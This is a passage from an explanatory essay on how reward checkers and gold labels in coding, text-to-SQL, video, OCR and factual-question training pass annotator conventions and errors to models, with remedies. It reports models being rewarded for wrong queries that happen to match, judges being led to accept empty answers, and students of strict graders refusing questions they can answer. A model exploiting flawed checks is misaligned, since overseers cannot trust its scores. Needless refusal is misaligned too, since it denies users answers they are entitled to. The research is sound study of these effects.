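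Even so, a single maintainer's decision is an uncertain guide to what the project wants, because these reviewers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Some of these rejections may be due to the setting, since the issues were old, the projects' standards may have changed, and the reviewers could not run the usual automatic checks. The reviewers also rated the human patches, on average, 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to concern final details that one reviewer would insist on changing and another would let pass.

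Some of those details are probably personal conventions. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their gaps could reflect the strictness of either the project or the reviewer. Scikit-learn had two reviewers, but METR divided the patches between them. If two maintainers of one project had reviewed the same patches, their agreement would have shown how much of the standard they shared.

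METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audits, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test would reject some valid fix, while METR's maintainers judged patches that models had written, many of which were probably wrong anyway. METR did not choose the patches at random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

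Companies that train coding models now look for such tests before training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an "ambiguity judge", an AI agent that looks for tests that accept only some of the reasonable solutions. The agent first searches the repository for anything that would settle whether the tests are too narrow and, where practical, writes an alternative solution and runs the tests on it. Reflection AI discards the tasks that fail this check.

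Such a judge still has to decide what the issue means. In MONAI-2454, from a medical-imaging library, the issue reports that a conversion function adds a dimension to arrays that should have none. The test also runs the function on the plain number 5. One of the two models in Zhang and colleagues' audit held that the issue concerned only arrays, so the test went beyond it. The other pointed out that the issue names the underlying cause and demonstrates it with a plain number, so a fix that leaves numbers broken does not solve the problem. The models still disagreed after seeing each other's patches and debating.

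## Database queries with original and corrected labels

The references for video moments, mathematics and software mostly come from work people did for another purpose. In database benchmarks, annotators wrote the references for the questions the model receives. Researchers have since corrected some of these references by hand and trained the same models on both versions.

In a text-to-SQL task, a model is given a question in English and a description of a database, a set of linked tables. It writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from such tables. BIRD, one of the most widely used collections of these tasks, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. Each question has a gold query, and many have a hint explaining what the question's terms mean in that database.

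### Comparing two result tables

The checker runs the model's query and the gold query on the same database and compares the results, not the wording of the queries. BIRD compares the results as sets, according to *ReToolSQL* (2026), so duplicate rows and row order don't matter. *Reward Blindness* (2026) gives the example of counting female students. A query that includes an unnecessary table of courses can still earn the full reward, but one that searches for "Female" when the database uses "F" earns nothing.

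Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, give an example in which two readings of a question produce different tables. The question asks for the loan ID, district and average salary for loans lasting 60 months. Both queries find the same 145 loans, but they identify the district differently:

| Query | Loan ID | District | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5043 | Nachod | 8369 |
| Model's | 5043 | 46 | 8369 |

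The number 46 is the database's code for Nachod. The checker rejects the model's query, although an expert reviewer accepted it. As with the extra column of totals in the earlier example, the better choice depends on who will use the table. BIRD's annotators did not always choose names. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, discuss a question that asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, whose gold query returns the driver's ID. The annotators may therefore have had no convention for choosing between names and codes.

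Duplicates distort a query's counts. Another BIRD question asks what percentage of the trading cards without a power value are in French. One table lists the cards and another lists their translations, so a card with five translations takes up five rows once a query joins the tables. Of the 31,053 cards without a power value, 14,892, or 48 per cent, have a French translation. The gold query counts rows instead of cards and returns 13 per cent. The SQL keyword DISTINCT would have made it count each card once. Jin and Zhu treat the gold query as wrong, though someone who regards every translated version as a separate card could defend it.

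The checker also accepts wrong queries that happen to return the right result. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes a model that averaged the prices of single items when it should have averaged order totals. It earned the reward because each order from the customer in question contained only one item. Zhu and Choi checked rewarded queries with a program that searches for a small database on which the rewarded query and the gold query return different results. Over 300 training steps, the program found such a database for 32.8 per cent of the rewarded queries. Some of these queries may be valid alternative readings, since the program tests only whether a query is equivalent to the gold one.

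### Training on both versions

Besides their mathematical experiments, Zhu and Kang drew 600 questions at random from BIRD's training set. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, and they repeated this until each item passed. A third helped settle the two disagreements. They changed 372 items, or 62 per cent.

Five open models were then trained on each version of the labels: Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. A model received a reward of 1 if its result matched the gold result, 0 if it did not, and −1 if it left out the required answer tags. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. PGFC, the noise-correction method that had failed in mathematics, did not reliably help here either.

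The test set was BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 498 questions. The company Arcwise had corrected 161 of them, and two of the study's authors inspected the corrections and found them sound. Different people therefore corrected the training and test labels, which limits how much the researchers' own habits could have favoured the corrected version. The researchers may still share habits with Arcwise's experts, such as returning every tied row. The other 337 test questions kept their original labels, and Jin and Zhu later found faults in 102 of these. If those faults resemble the ones in the training set, they would have favoured the models trained on the original labels.

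The corrected training set may also have had clearer questions, so the first study's gap may reflect better prompts as well as better gold queries. In a larger follow-up by an overlapping team, Zhu and Choi corrected about 2,500 training items, changing 52 per cent of the gold queries, 26 per cent of the questions and 18 per cent of the hints. Judging by its file names, the first study's corrected set also appears to have had only 588 items, 12 fewer than the original, but that difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

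The follow-up provides a better test of whether the correctors' habits explain the gain. Zhu and Choi trained Qwen3-235B on their corrected items and compared it with the same model trained on BIRD's original training set, which is almost four times as large:

| Test set | Source of the test labels | Gain from corrected training data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev, only gold queries corrected | Arcwise and an overlapping team | 16.1 |
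| BIRD Mini-Dev, questions and hints also corrected | Arcwise and an overlapping team | 11.0 |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite questions | Spider 2.0's makers | 11.8 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Spider 2.0's makers | 14.0 |

The gains on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark from another team, are about as large as those on BIRD, so a preference for the correctors' own style is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. In a separate comparison with a different model, Kimi-K2.6, training on the original labels lowered accuracy on the two BIRD tests by 7.0 and 5.0 points, while training on the corrected labels raised it by 7.2 and 5.0.

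### How many of the faults were conventions?

These gains probably do not strongly support inheritance, because Jin and Zhu's audit suggests that the corrections did not mainly replace one acceptable answer with another. An AI agent ran test queries and wrote a report on each item. Two researchers independently reviewed every item it flagged, and the team then looked for similar faults elsewhere. They found faults in 263 of BIRD Mini-Dev's 498 items (52.8 per cent) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public gold queries (62.8 per cent).

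Jin and Zhu sorted the faults into four types, which can overlap. The table gives each type's share of the faulty items, with the closest category in the terms used here:

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev (%) | Spider 2.0-Snow (%) | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query contradicts the question | 29 | 49 | Error |
| The query misreads the data or the tables | 58 | 58 | Mostly error |
| The query or hint relies on wrong domain knowledge | 11 | 12 | Mostly error |
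| The question has several readings or leaves the output unclear | 30 | 24 | Ambiguity, sometimes settled by a convention |

About 70 per cent of the faulty BIRD items and 76 per cent of the faulty Spider items have no fault of the last type. Most of these items contain plain errors. In one BIRD training example, the question is about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but the gold query selects tweets with more than 10.

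Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, also found mostly errors, classifying 134 of 166 faulty BIRD items as incorrect SQL and only 14 as ambiguous questions. Their collection exaggerates the share of incorrect SQL, since they chose many items because BIRD's makers had later changed the gold query. In a random sample of 200 items, they judged 34 per cent faulty, well below Jin and Zhu's figure for Mini-Dev. Earlier audits of BIRD and the original Spider benchmark found fault rates from 7 to over 50 per cent, partly because relabellers follow different conventions about what counts as a fault.

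Neither team has a category for conventions, so the share of faulty items that involve them is unknown, but some examples fit the definition. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the gold query removes quotation marks from the results, although the questions don't require this, and a model that leaves the marks in fails. These seven make up 9 per cent of the faulty Spider items.

BIRD's annotators also tended to answer questions about the highest or lowest value by sorting the rows and keeping only the first, which discards ties. This is an error for "Name the movies with the most ratings" if several movies tie. For "Name a movie with the most ratings", any of the tied movies would be correct, and always keeping the first would be a convention.

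Some annotator conventions are stated in the prompt. In nine questions about patients, the hint tells the model to calculate age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. Jin and Zhu count this as an error because it ignores whether the patient has had a birthday yet this year. A model that follows the hint is obeying the prompt, so the reward does not have to teach it an unstated rule.

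The retraining experiments therefore mainly show that wrong labels do harm. They are only weak evidence that rewards inherit annotator conventions, because most of the corrections seem to have replaced wrong answers with right ones.

### Habits that models picked up

Consistent labeling errors can still show whether models learn annotators' habits. BIRD's annotators often left out DISTINCT where a query needed it. Zhu and Choi report that a model trained on the uncorrected labels used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. Comparing this with the untrained model's count would show how many of the failures came from the labels.

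Jin and Zhu found a similar pattern when they rescored 16 text-to-SQL systems on 100 random BIRD questions, 48 of which they had corrected. In two of these questions, the annotators had left out DISTINCT. CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, also left it out, and its answers counted as correct under the original labels. CHESS, which used GPT-4o without further training, got no credit for either question until the researchers corrected the labels.

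The corrections changed the systems' accuracy by −7 to +31 per cent in relative terms. CodeS-15B fell from 56 to 52 per cent, while CHESS rose from 62 to 81 per cent and moved from seventh place to joint first. Some systems moved nine places, but the test is so small that each question is worth a full percentage point.

The four systems with fine-tuned query-writing models gained 2 points on average, compared with 10 for the other twelve. The relabelling of ImageNet showed the same pattern. But most of the fine-tuned systems here learned by imitation, and they generally used smaller models than the others, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of a reward.

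Pei and colleagues attribute a similar difference to conventions. They collected expert judgements on 585 model-written queries and found that result comparison agreed with the experts only weakly (kappa = 0.26). They then built a language-model judge that first decides, without seeing the gold query, whether a query answers the question, and then uses the gold query to look for mistakes. Using OpenAI's o3, the judge reached a kappa of 0.80 with the experts.

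On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent by result comparison and 88.9 per cent according to this judge. CSC-SQL, which was trained with GRPO, scored higher than GPT-5 by result comparison (71.5) but lower according to the judge (78.3). Across all the systems tested, the judge's score exceeded the result-comparison score by an average of 13 points for those that relied on prompting and 3 points for the fine-tuned ones. Pei and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches models to mimic the dataset's style.

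That is probably part of the explanation, but wrong gold queries account for roughly 45 per cent of the disagreements between the two scores, so fine-tuned models may be matching errors as well as style. Weaker models also tend to have smaller gaps, because they write fewer correct queries for the checker to reject. The difference between fine-tuned and prompted systems is smaller among those that the judge scored at about 80 per cent. In that group, the gap was 6.8 points for CSC-SQL and 10.6 for OmniSQL, both fine-tuned, compared with about 11.7 for two systems that relied on prompting.

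Some questions still have several valid answers after the labels are corrected. Zhu and Choi's best model scored 93 to 94 per cent on the two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, about the same as human experts. Zhu and Choi judged that in 69 per cent of the remaining failures, the model had read an ambiguous question in a valid way that differed from the gold query's reading.

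## Reward checks that aim at the task rather than the convention

Correcting the labels still leaves the checker with one gold answer, even when the question allows several. The answers it accepts therefore don't match the answers that would satisfy the person asking. Developers can make the prompt more specific, so that fewer answers satisfy the request, or make the check more tolerant, so that it accepts more. They can also keep the annotators' convention out of training and apply it afterwards.

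### Stating the convention in the prompt

Including an instruction such as "give the fraction in lowest terms" or "include two seconds before and after the action" in the prompt makes the convention part of the task. An unreduced fraction is then a wrong answer, and the checker should reject it.

Liu and colleagues did this with software tasks. They gave an AI agent the issue, the developers' fix and the tests, and let it change only the text of the issue. In 1,233 of the 7,500 tasks that the team kept for training, or about a sixth, the agent added behaviour that the tests checked but the issue had not mentioned. A model trained on the 7,500 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints than one trained on 7,500 rejected tasks in their original wording. The two sets differed in the quality of their tests as well as their wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much the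 rewriting contributed. The earlier case from Zhang and colleagues is more direct, because adding the required error message to the prompt was enough for the model to solve a task it had always failed.

Prompt writers can state a convention only if they know it, and their description can still miss it. When Xu and colleagues asked a model for the whole activity around an action, its score rose much less than when they added two seconds to each side. A prompt can also give away part of the solution, as when asking for a function called `get_annotation` reveals that the fix needs a new function.

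Users rarely write such detailed prompts, and a model trained on one stated convention may keep following it when the prompt doesn't mention it. Developers could reduce this risk by varying the instruction. For example, half the prompts might ask for the action alone and half for the action plus two seconds before and after it, and a program would adjust the reference to match. The reward would then favour following the instruction over applying a fixed convention.

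### Accepting more of the right answers

In mathematics, a checker can sometimes test the condition in the question instead of comparing the answer with a key. The earlier question asks for a positive integer n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. A program can compute the value for a submitted n and try to factor it. It would accept 40, 41 and 44 (which gives 2,021 = 43 × 47) without anyone listing these answers. The method suits questions whose answers are easier to check than to find.

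For other questions, developers can add equivalence rules and test them on rewritten reference answers, as Xin did, or they can list several reference answers. Listing more answers may not help much, though. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly in VeriFree, a method that replaces the checker with the probability the model assigns to the reference answer.

In code, the equivalent is to test what a program does rather than how its parts fit together. In the earlier task about missing help text, the test checked the value that `usage()` returned, so it rejected a fix that printed the text. A test that ran the tool from the command line and searched the output for the missing option would accept both fixes. Good tests like this are hard to produce automatically. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9 per cent of the repair tests that a language model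 wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### Unit tests for reading documents

*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) uses small tests to train a model that turns images of pages into text. Such models are often scored by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into a reference text. That score depends on arbitrary choices in the reference. A caption beside two paragraphs could reasonably come before or after them, but edit distance penalizes whichever position the reference does not use. It can even give partial credit to an output that puts the caption between the paragraphs.

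A unit test can instead check whether the first paragraph comes before the second with nothing in between, so both sensible positions pass. Other tests check the relative positions of table cells, or whether a formula looks the same once typeset, whatever code produced it.

The team had spent hours writing and checking such tests by hand for a benchmark. For training, they had Claude Sonnet 4 study pages from real documents and write web pages that looked similar. A program then extracted tests from their source code. The model in training saw an image of the generated page, not the original, so any word Claude misread appeared the same way in the image and the tests, and the tests were still correct. The method produced 30,381 tests from 2,186 pages at about $0.12 a page, or roughly $260 in total.

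For each page, the model wrote 28 transcriptions, and the main reward was the share of tests each one passed. Reinforcement learning, followed by averaging the weights of six runs, raised the benchmark score from 78.3 to 82.4 overall and from 77.9 to 84.9 on tables. The benchmark uses the same kinds of test as the reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what those tests check. Infinity-Parser, a rival system trained with GRPO on a different reward, scored 82.5 according to its developers. The results therefore show that unit tests work as a reward, but not that they work better than the alternatives.

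Some of the tests also enforce a convention by rewarding the model for leaving out headers, footers and page numbers. That suits someone who wants clean text to read aloud, but a lawyer who cites documents by page needs the numbers. The rule is easy to find here, though, and a developer with different users could delete those tests.

### Tolerances based on annotators' disagreement

For video, many developers make the reward less sensitive to exact edges. *RAVEN* (2025), a system for finding violations in video advertisements, gives a reward of 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, as a protection against noisy annotation. But it adds a smaller reward for placing the edges close to the annotated ones:

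boundary reward = exp(−σ² [(start error)² + (end error)²])

This second reward can undo the protection. Suppose the annotator in the pouring example marked 9 to 14. The tight answer, 10 to 13, and the wide one, 8.5 to 14.5, both pass the IoU test. With σ set to 1, their boundary rewards are 0.14 and 0.61. In a GRPO group of six tight and two wide answers, the advantages are again −0.58 for the tight answers and +1.73 for the wide ones, however small the weight of the boundary reward.

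*SHUSH* (2026) designs a reward for video assistants that decide when to speak. A remark anywhere within the annotated span earns full credit, so the reward does not favour any particular moment in it. Outside the span, credit falls steadily to zero over as many seconds as the span lasts, up to a fixed cap. With a cap of four seconds, for example, a remark two seconds before an event lasting at least four seconds would earn half credit. Each remark can earn credit for only one event, and only one remark can earn credit for each event, which removes the incentive to talk constantly.

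Developers can set such tolerances by measuring how much annotators disagree. Several people mark the same few hundred items, and the developer chooses a tolerance that most careful answers satisfy. On Charades-STA, one annotator's interval reached an IoU of 0.5 with the median of the others on only 67 per cent of sentences, so this common threshold would fail a third of human answers. A lower threshold would pass more of them but also accept looser answers. An answer that contains the whole reference can be twice as long as the reference and still pass at 0.5, and 3.3 times as long at 0.3.

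Separate windows for the start and end partly avoid this problem. If five annotators mark the start of the pouring between seconds 8 and 10 and the end between seconds 13 and 15, the checker can accept any interval whose edges fall in those windows. Both 10 to 13 and 8 to 15 pass, but a 20-second interval fails.

Windows built this way still reflect any habit the annotators share. If all five add a lead-in, an answer without one will fall outside the windows. The people who set the windows should therefore see only the prompt, and preferably be people who will use the results.

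### Rewarding several annotators' answers

A developer with several labels per item could reward each answer by its average agreement with all of them. As in the refrigerator example, this favours the majority's habit rather than preserving the variety in the labels. If two thirds of annotators add a lead-in, the model earns the most reward by always adding it, not by adding it two thirds of the time.

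Scoring each answer against its closest label gives both habits a reward of 1, but it also lets one careless annotator make a wrong answer acceptable. Suppose each of five annotators makes an independent mistake on 5 per cent of items. At least one label would be wrong on about 23 per cent of items, but two or more would be wrong on only 2.3 per cent. Accepting an answer only when at least two annotators support it would remove most of these mistakes, but it would also reject any valid answer that only one annotator gave.

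Either version multiplies the cost of labelling by the number of annotators. None of the training experiments described so far used such a reward, so these figures show what it would favour but don't measure how well it would work.

### Removing or repairing flawed items

Removing flawed items can shrink a dataset a lot. Liu and colleagues kept only 42 per cent of the 17,861 tasks they audited. The largest group of rejects consisted of 5,351 tasks whose tests accepted wrong patches. The researchers then used an automatic procedure to strengthen 4,909 of those test suites.

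In the single-run comparison described earlier, the model trained on the stronger tests solved 59.1 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained on the original tests reached no more than 55.5 per cent in 350 steps. During training, the first model appeared to learn more slowly because it got no credit for patches that didn't work.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong references. Rechecking helps less with conventions, because a reference that follows a convention is correct and an auditor checking for correctness will approve it.

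A stricter filter can also distort the data. Suppose a developer relabels the action in each video and discards every item whose reference has an IoU below 0.5 with the new label. If the references add two seconds on each side, the filter removes every event shorter than four seconds and keeps the longer ones, whose references still include the extra seconds.

### Adding the convention after training

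Xu and colleagues did this with RELAY, using 20 labelled queries to choose the two-second margin. The next table shows the share of queries for which each system found the right video and marked the moment with an IoU of at least 0.5. VideoSearch-R1 was trained on the benchmarks' labels.

| Benchmark | RELAY (%) | RELAY with margin (%) | VideoSearch-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-FIG | 11.8 | 21.4 | 13.4 |
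| DiDeMo-FIG | 14.9 | 32.4 | 30.2 |
| ActivityNet-FIG | 22.4 | 24.9 | 22.3 |

RELAY also finds the right video more often than VideoSearch-R1, so its lead does not come only from the edges of its intervals. The main advantage of RELAY's approach is that users can change the convention. Someone who wants exact edges can turn the margin off, and someone with a different convention needs a few labelled examples instead of a new training run. VideoSearch-R1 has already learned the convention during training, and adding the margin to its Charades-FIG answers lowers its score.

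The approach works only for conventions that a short rule can describe. On ActivityNet-FIG, where moments are long, the margin adds just 2.5 points. On DiDeMo-FIG, RELAY with the margin still trails VideoSearch-R1 by 16.4 to 19.7 per cent at an IoU of 0.7, because a margin does not reproduce the labels' five-second grid. A program can reduce fractions or format code after the model has finished, but it cannot supply a function name that appears only in a hidden test. A developer who avoids the labels also loses whatever the model would have learned from them about the task.

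### The cost of a more tolerant checker

A checker that accepts more right answers often accepts more wrong ones too. Tao and colleagues measured both acceptance rates on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The last column below is J, the strength of the training signal if errors are random.

| Checker | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules in the verl toolkit | 10.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
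| math-verify library | 38.6 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| math-verify checker in verl | 68.4 | 0.0 | 0.68 |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5 | 6.3 | 0.43 |
| Reward model, pass mark 7 | 62.4 | 18.1 | 0.44 |
| Reward model, pass mark 5 | 73.8 | 23.9 | 0.50 |
| Reward model, pass mark 3 | 84.2 | 33.5 | 0.51 |
| Reward model, pass mark 1 | 91.7 | 46.4 | 0.45 |

Lowering the reward model's pass mark from 7 to 1 raises its acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers by nearly 30 points, so J hardly changes. A better rule checker can sometimes avoid this trade-off, since the best one accepts far more right answers than the simplest and no wrong ones. It makes sense to improve the rules first and accept the trade-off only for answers that rules cannot handle.

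Wrong acceptances also seem to do more damage than wrong rejections at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiment with Python problems, with J at 0.3, the model solved 16.0 per cent of problems when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 per cent when most were wrong acceptances.

A common compromise is to have a language model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiment, this produced a small gain but made training take 25.7 per cent longer. The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, on general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47 per cent of correct answers.

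Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, uses a rule to accept or reject each answer and a reward model to rank answers within each group. The reward ranges can be narrow, for example −0.1 to 0.1 for rejected answers and 0.9 to 1.1 for accepted ones. On problems that are hard to check, a model trained this way scored 66.3 per cent, compared with 57.1 when trained with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

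However, HERO would not remove a convention. If the rule rejects a tight interval and accepts a wide one, the wide one always gets more reward. When the rule accepts every answer in a group, an ordinary checker gives the model no training signal, but HERO still gives more reward to the answers that the reward model scores higher. It could therefore add the reward model's biases to the annotators' conventions.

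### Replacing the rule with a model judge

A language model can judge an answer against a reference, which lets it recognize a paraphrase that a string comparison would miss. It can also judge without a reference, so developers don't need an answer key, but the model then has to recall the answer or work it out.

A verifier that is highly accurate on a fixed set of answers may still give a poor reward. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a small verifier to recognize more right answers and accept fewer wrong ones. When they used it as part of the reward, the model being trained reached a best average score of 55.6 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent using the verifier before that training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the model got worse. Judges can also be led to accept empty answers. A different verifier, which gives a verdict without writing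 out its reasoning, stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns from its grader. In 814 runs, they taught models, which they call students, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The main students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each run, they trained a student with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 others. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

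The graders included an answer key that compared strings, language models of about the students' size without access to the reference, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge with access to the reference. At its default setting, the small Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that its students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter settings, which accepted only 50 or 35 per cent of the untrained student's answers.

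The next table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A right answer scores 100 and "I don't know" scores 50. The last column covers 187 capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama knew before training. None of these questions appeared in the training set.

| Grader | Score on new questions | Known capitals refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
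| Answer key | 83.7 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0 |
| Judge that sees the reference | 85.9 | 0 |
| Small judge, default setting | 81.7 | 0 |
| Small judge, accepts 50% | 74.3 | 88 |
| Small judge, accepts 35% | 69.0 | 98 |

The training set included twelve capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the strictest judge rejected eleven of those answers. To test whether these rejections caused Llama's refusals, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts of another judge, set to accept 35 per cent of answers, and changed only the verdicts on these twelve. Llama refused to name 31 per cent of the capitals it knew when all twelve answers were accepted, and 97 per cent when all twelve were rejected. Llama still knew the capitals. When the researchers prevented models trained with the strictest Qwen judge from saying "I don't know", the models got 94 per cent of the refused capitals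 right.

Mistakes about single answers spread much less. A judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The graders' knowledge hardly spread either, and led to corrections in about one in a hundred answers to new questions.

This contrast matches the difference between scattered labelling errors, which a student can memorize one by one, and conventions, which it can apply to questions it has never seen. A grader that favoured long answers also made students write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This is direct evidence that a reward can pass on a habit of form, although the habit came from a grader the researchers designed rather than from human annotators.

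Answer keys can cause similar trouble. On NQ-open, another set of factual questions, the string comparison rejected 37 to 39 per cent of the students' correct answers. These rejections affected all kinds of question, and Llama learned to say "I don't know" to 70 per cent of new questions. It scored slightly lower than before training.

Combining judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same right answers. A majority vote of five judges still led the two students to refuse 85 and 95 per cent of the capitals they knew. Yue and Vance instead sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student and used the most common answer as the key if at least 20 agreed. On average, this worked almost as well as the real answer key, and Llama refused only 11 per cent of the capitals. But this method reinforces whatever the model already tends to say, so it would replace the annotators'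 conventions with the model's own.

The experiments used fairly small models and short answers, and students could always decline to answer. If they couldn't decline, training with a biased judge might instead change how they phrase or choose answers. Yue and Vance suggest a check that takes little effort. Before training, the judge grades answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and the rejections are counted for each kind of question. The same check would work for a rule-based checker, with rejections counted by answer form or by the source of the reference.

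### A crossed-label test for inheritance

The control run with opposite references becomes a full test for inheritance if the developer also scores each model on every set of labels. For video, one model could train on tight labels, which mark only the action, and the other on wide labels, which add two seconds on each side. The developer then scores both models against the tight labels, the wide labels and a third set, which should come from people who saw only the prompts, preferably future users.

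The numbers below are invented. They give R@0.5 on new questions, as a percentage:

| Model | Tight labels | Wide labels | Independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| *If training teaches the task* | | | |
| Trained on tight labels | 70 | 65 | 68 |
| Trained on wide labels | 66 | 69 | 67 |
| *If training teaches the habit* | | | |
| Trained on tight labels | 70 | 42 | 50 |
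| Trained on wide labels | 44 | 69 | 48 |

On the labels that match their training, the models score 70 and 69 in both cases, so an ordinary benchmark would not distinguish them. Two calculations do. The first measures how much a model gains from a match between its training and test labels:

own-label advantage = ½ [(tight model − wide model, on tight labels) + (wide model − tight model, on wide labels)]

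The own-label advantage is 4 points if training teaches the task and 26.5 points if it teaches the annotators' convention. The average gain on the independent labels is 18.5 points in the first case and zero in the second. Real models will often show both a large own-label advantage and a gain on the independent labels, because they learn to find the event and to copy where the annotators place its edges.

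The independent labels also follow a convention, so a developer should report each model's score on them as well as the average. If the tight model does much better on them, the independent annotators probably mark events tightly. The test should also include several training runs per label set, because small differences can arise by chance. With 870 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The test won't detect any annotator habit that the tight and wide labels share.

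*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* comes closest to this test. Comparing TimeLens-8B before and after its retraining on the original Charades-STA labels gives an own-label advantage of about 22 points. Across nine other model configurations, the rankings under the two label sets correlated at only 0.15.

However, the retrained model started from one that had already learned the TimeLens labels, and the method was not an ordinary IoU reward. The study also lacked a third set of labels for the same videos, which Otani and colleagues' annotations could supply. A full test would then need only the paired training runs.

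### Choosing a remedy for mathematics, code and perception

The best remedy depends mainly on whether a program can recognize the other valid answers.

| Field | Start with | If that is not enough | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better equivalence rules, and programs that test the condition in the question | A model judge that sees the key and reviews only rejected answers | The judge accepts wrong answers |
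| Code | Tests of behaviour, tried on correct patches that differ from the developers' own | State the required names, messages or output columns in the prompt | The prompt gives away part of the solution, or the new tests are too loose |
| Video and images | New labels from several people, with a range for each edge | Train on literal edges and add a margin for users who want one | The new annotators share a habit |

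In mathematics, widening the check is often easy. Code is more likely to need both a wider check and a prompt that states the required convention. Behavioural tests can accept different designs, but other software may depend on an exact function name, in which case the prompt should state that name. Database queries are similar, because a program that reads the result may need particular columns.

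Better programs help least in perception, so developers there have the most reason to pay for independent labels and a crossed-label test. They can also satisfy users who disagree by adjusting the margin, which is easy to change after training.
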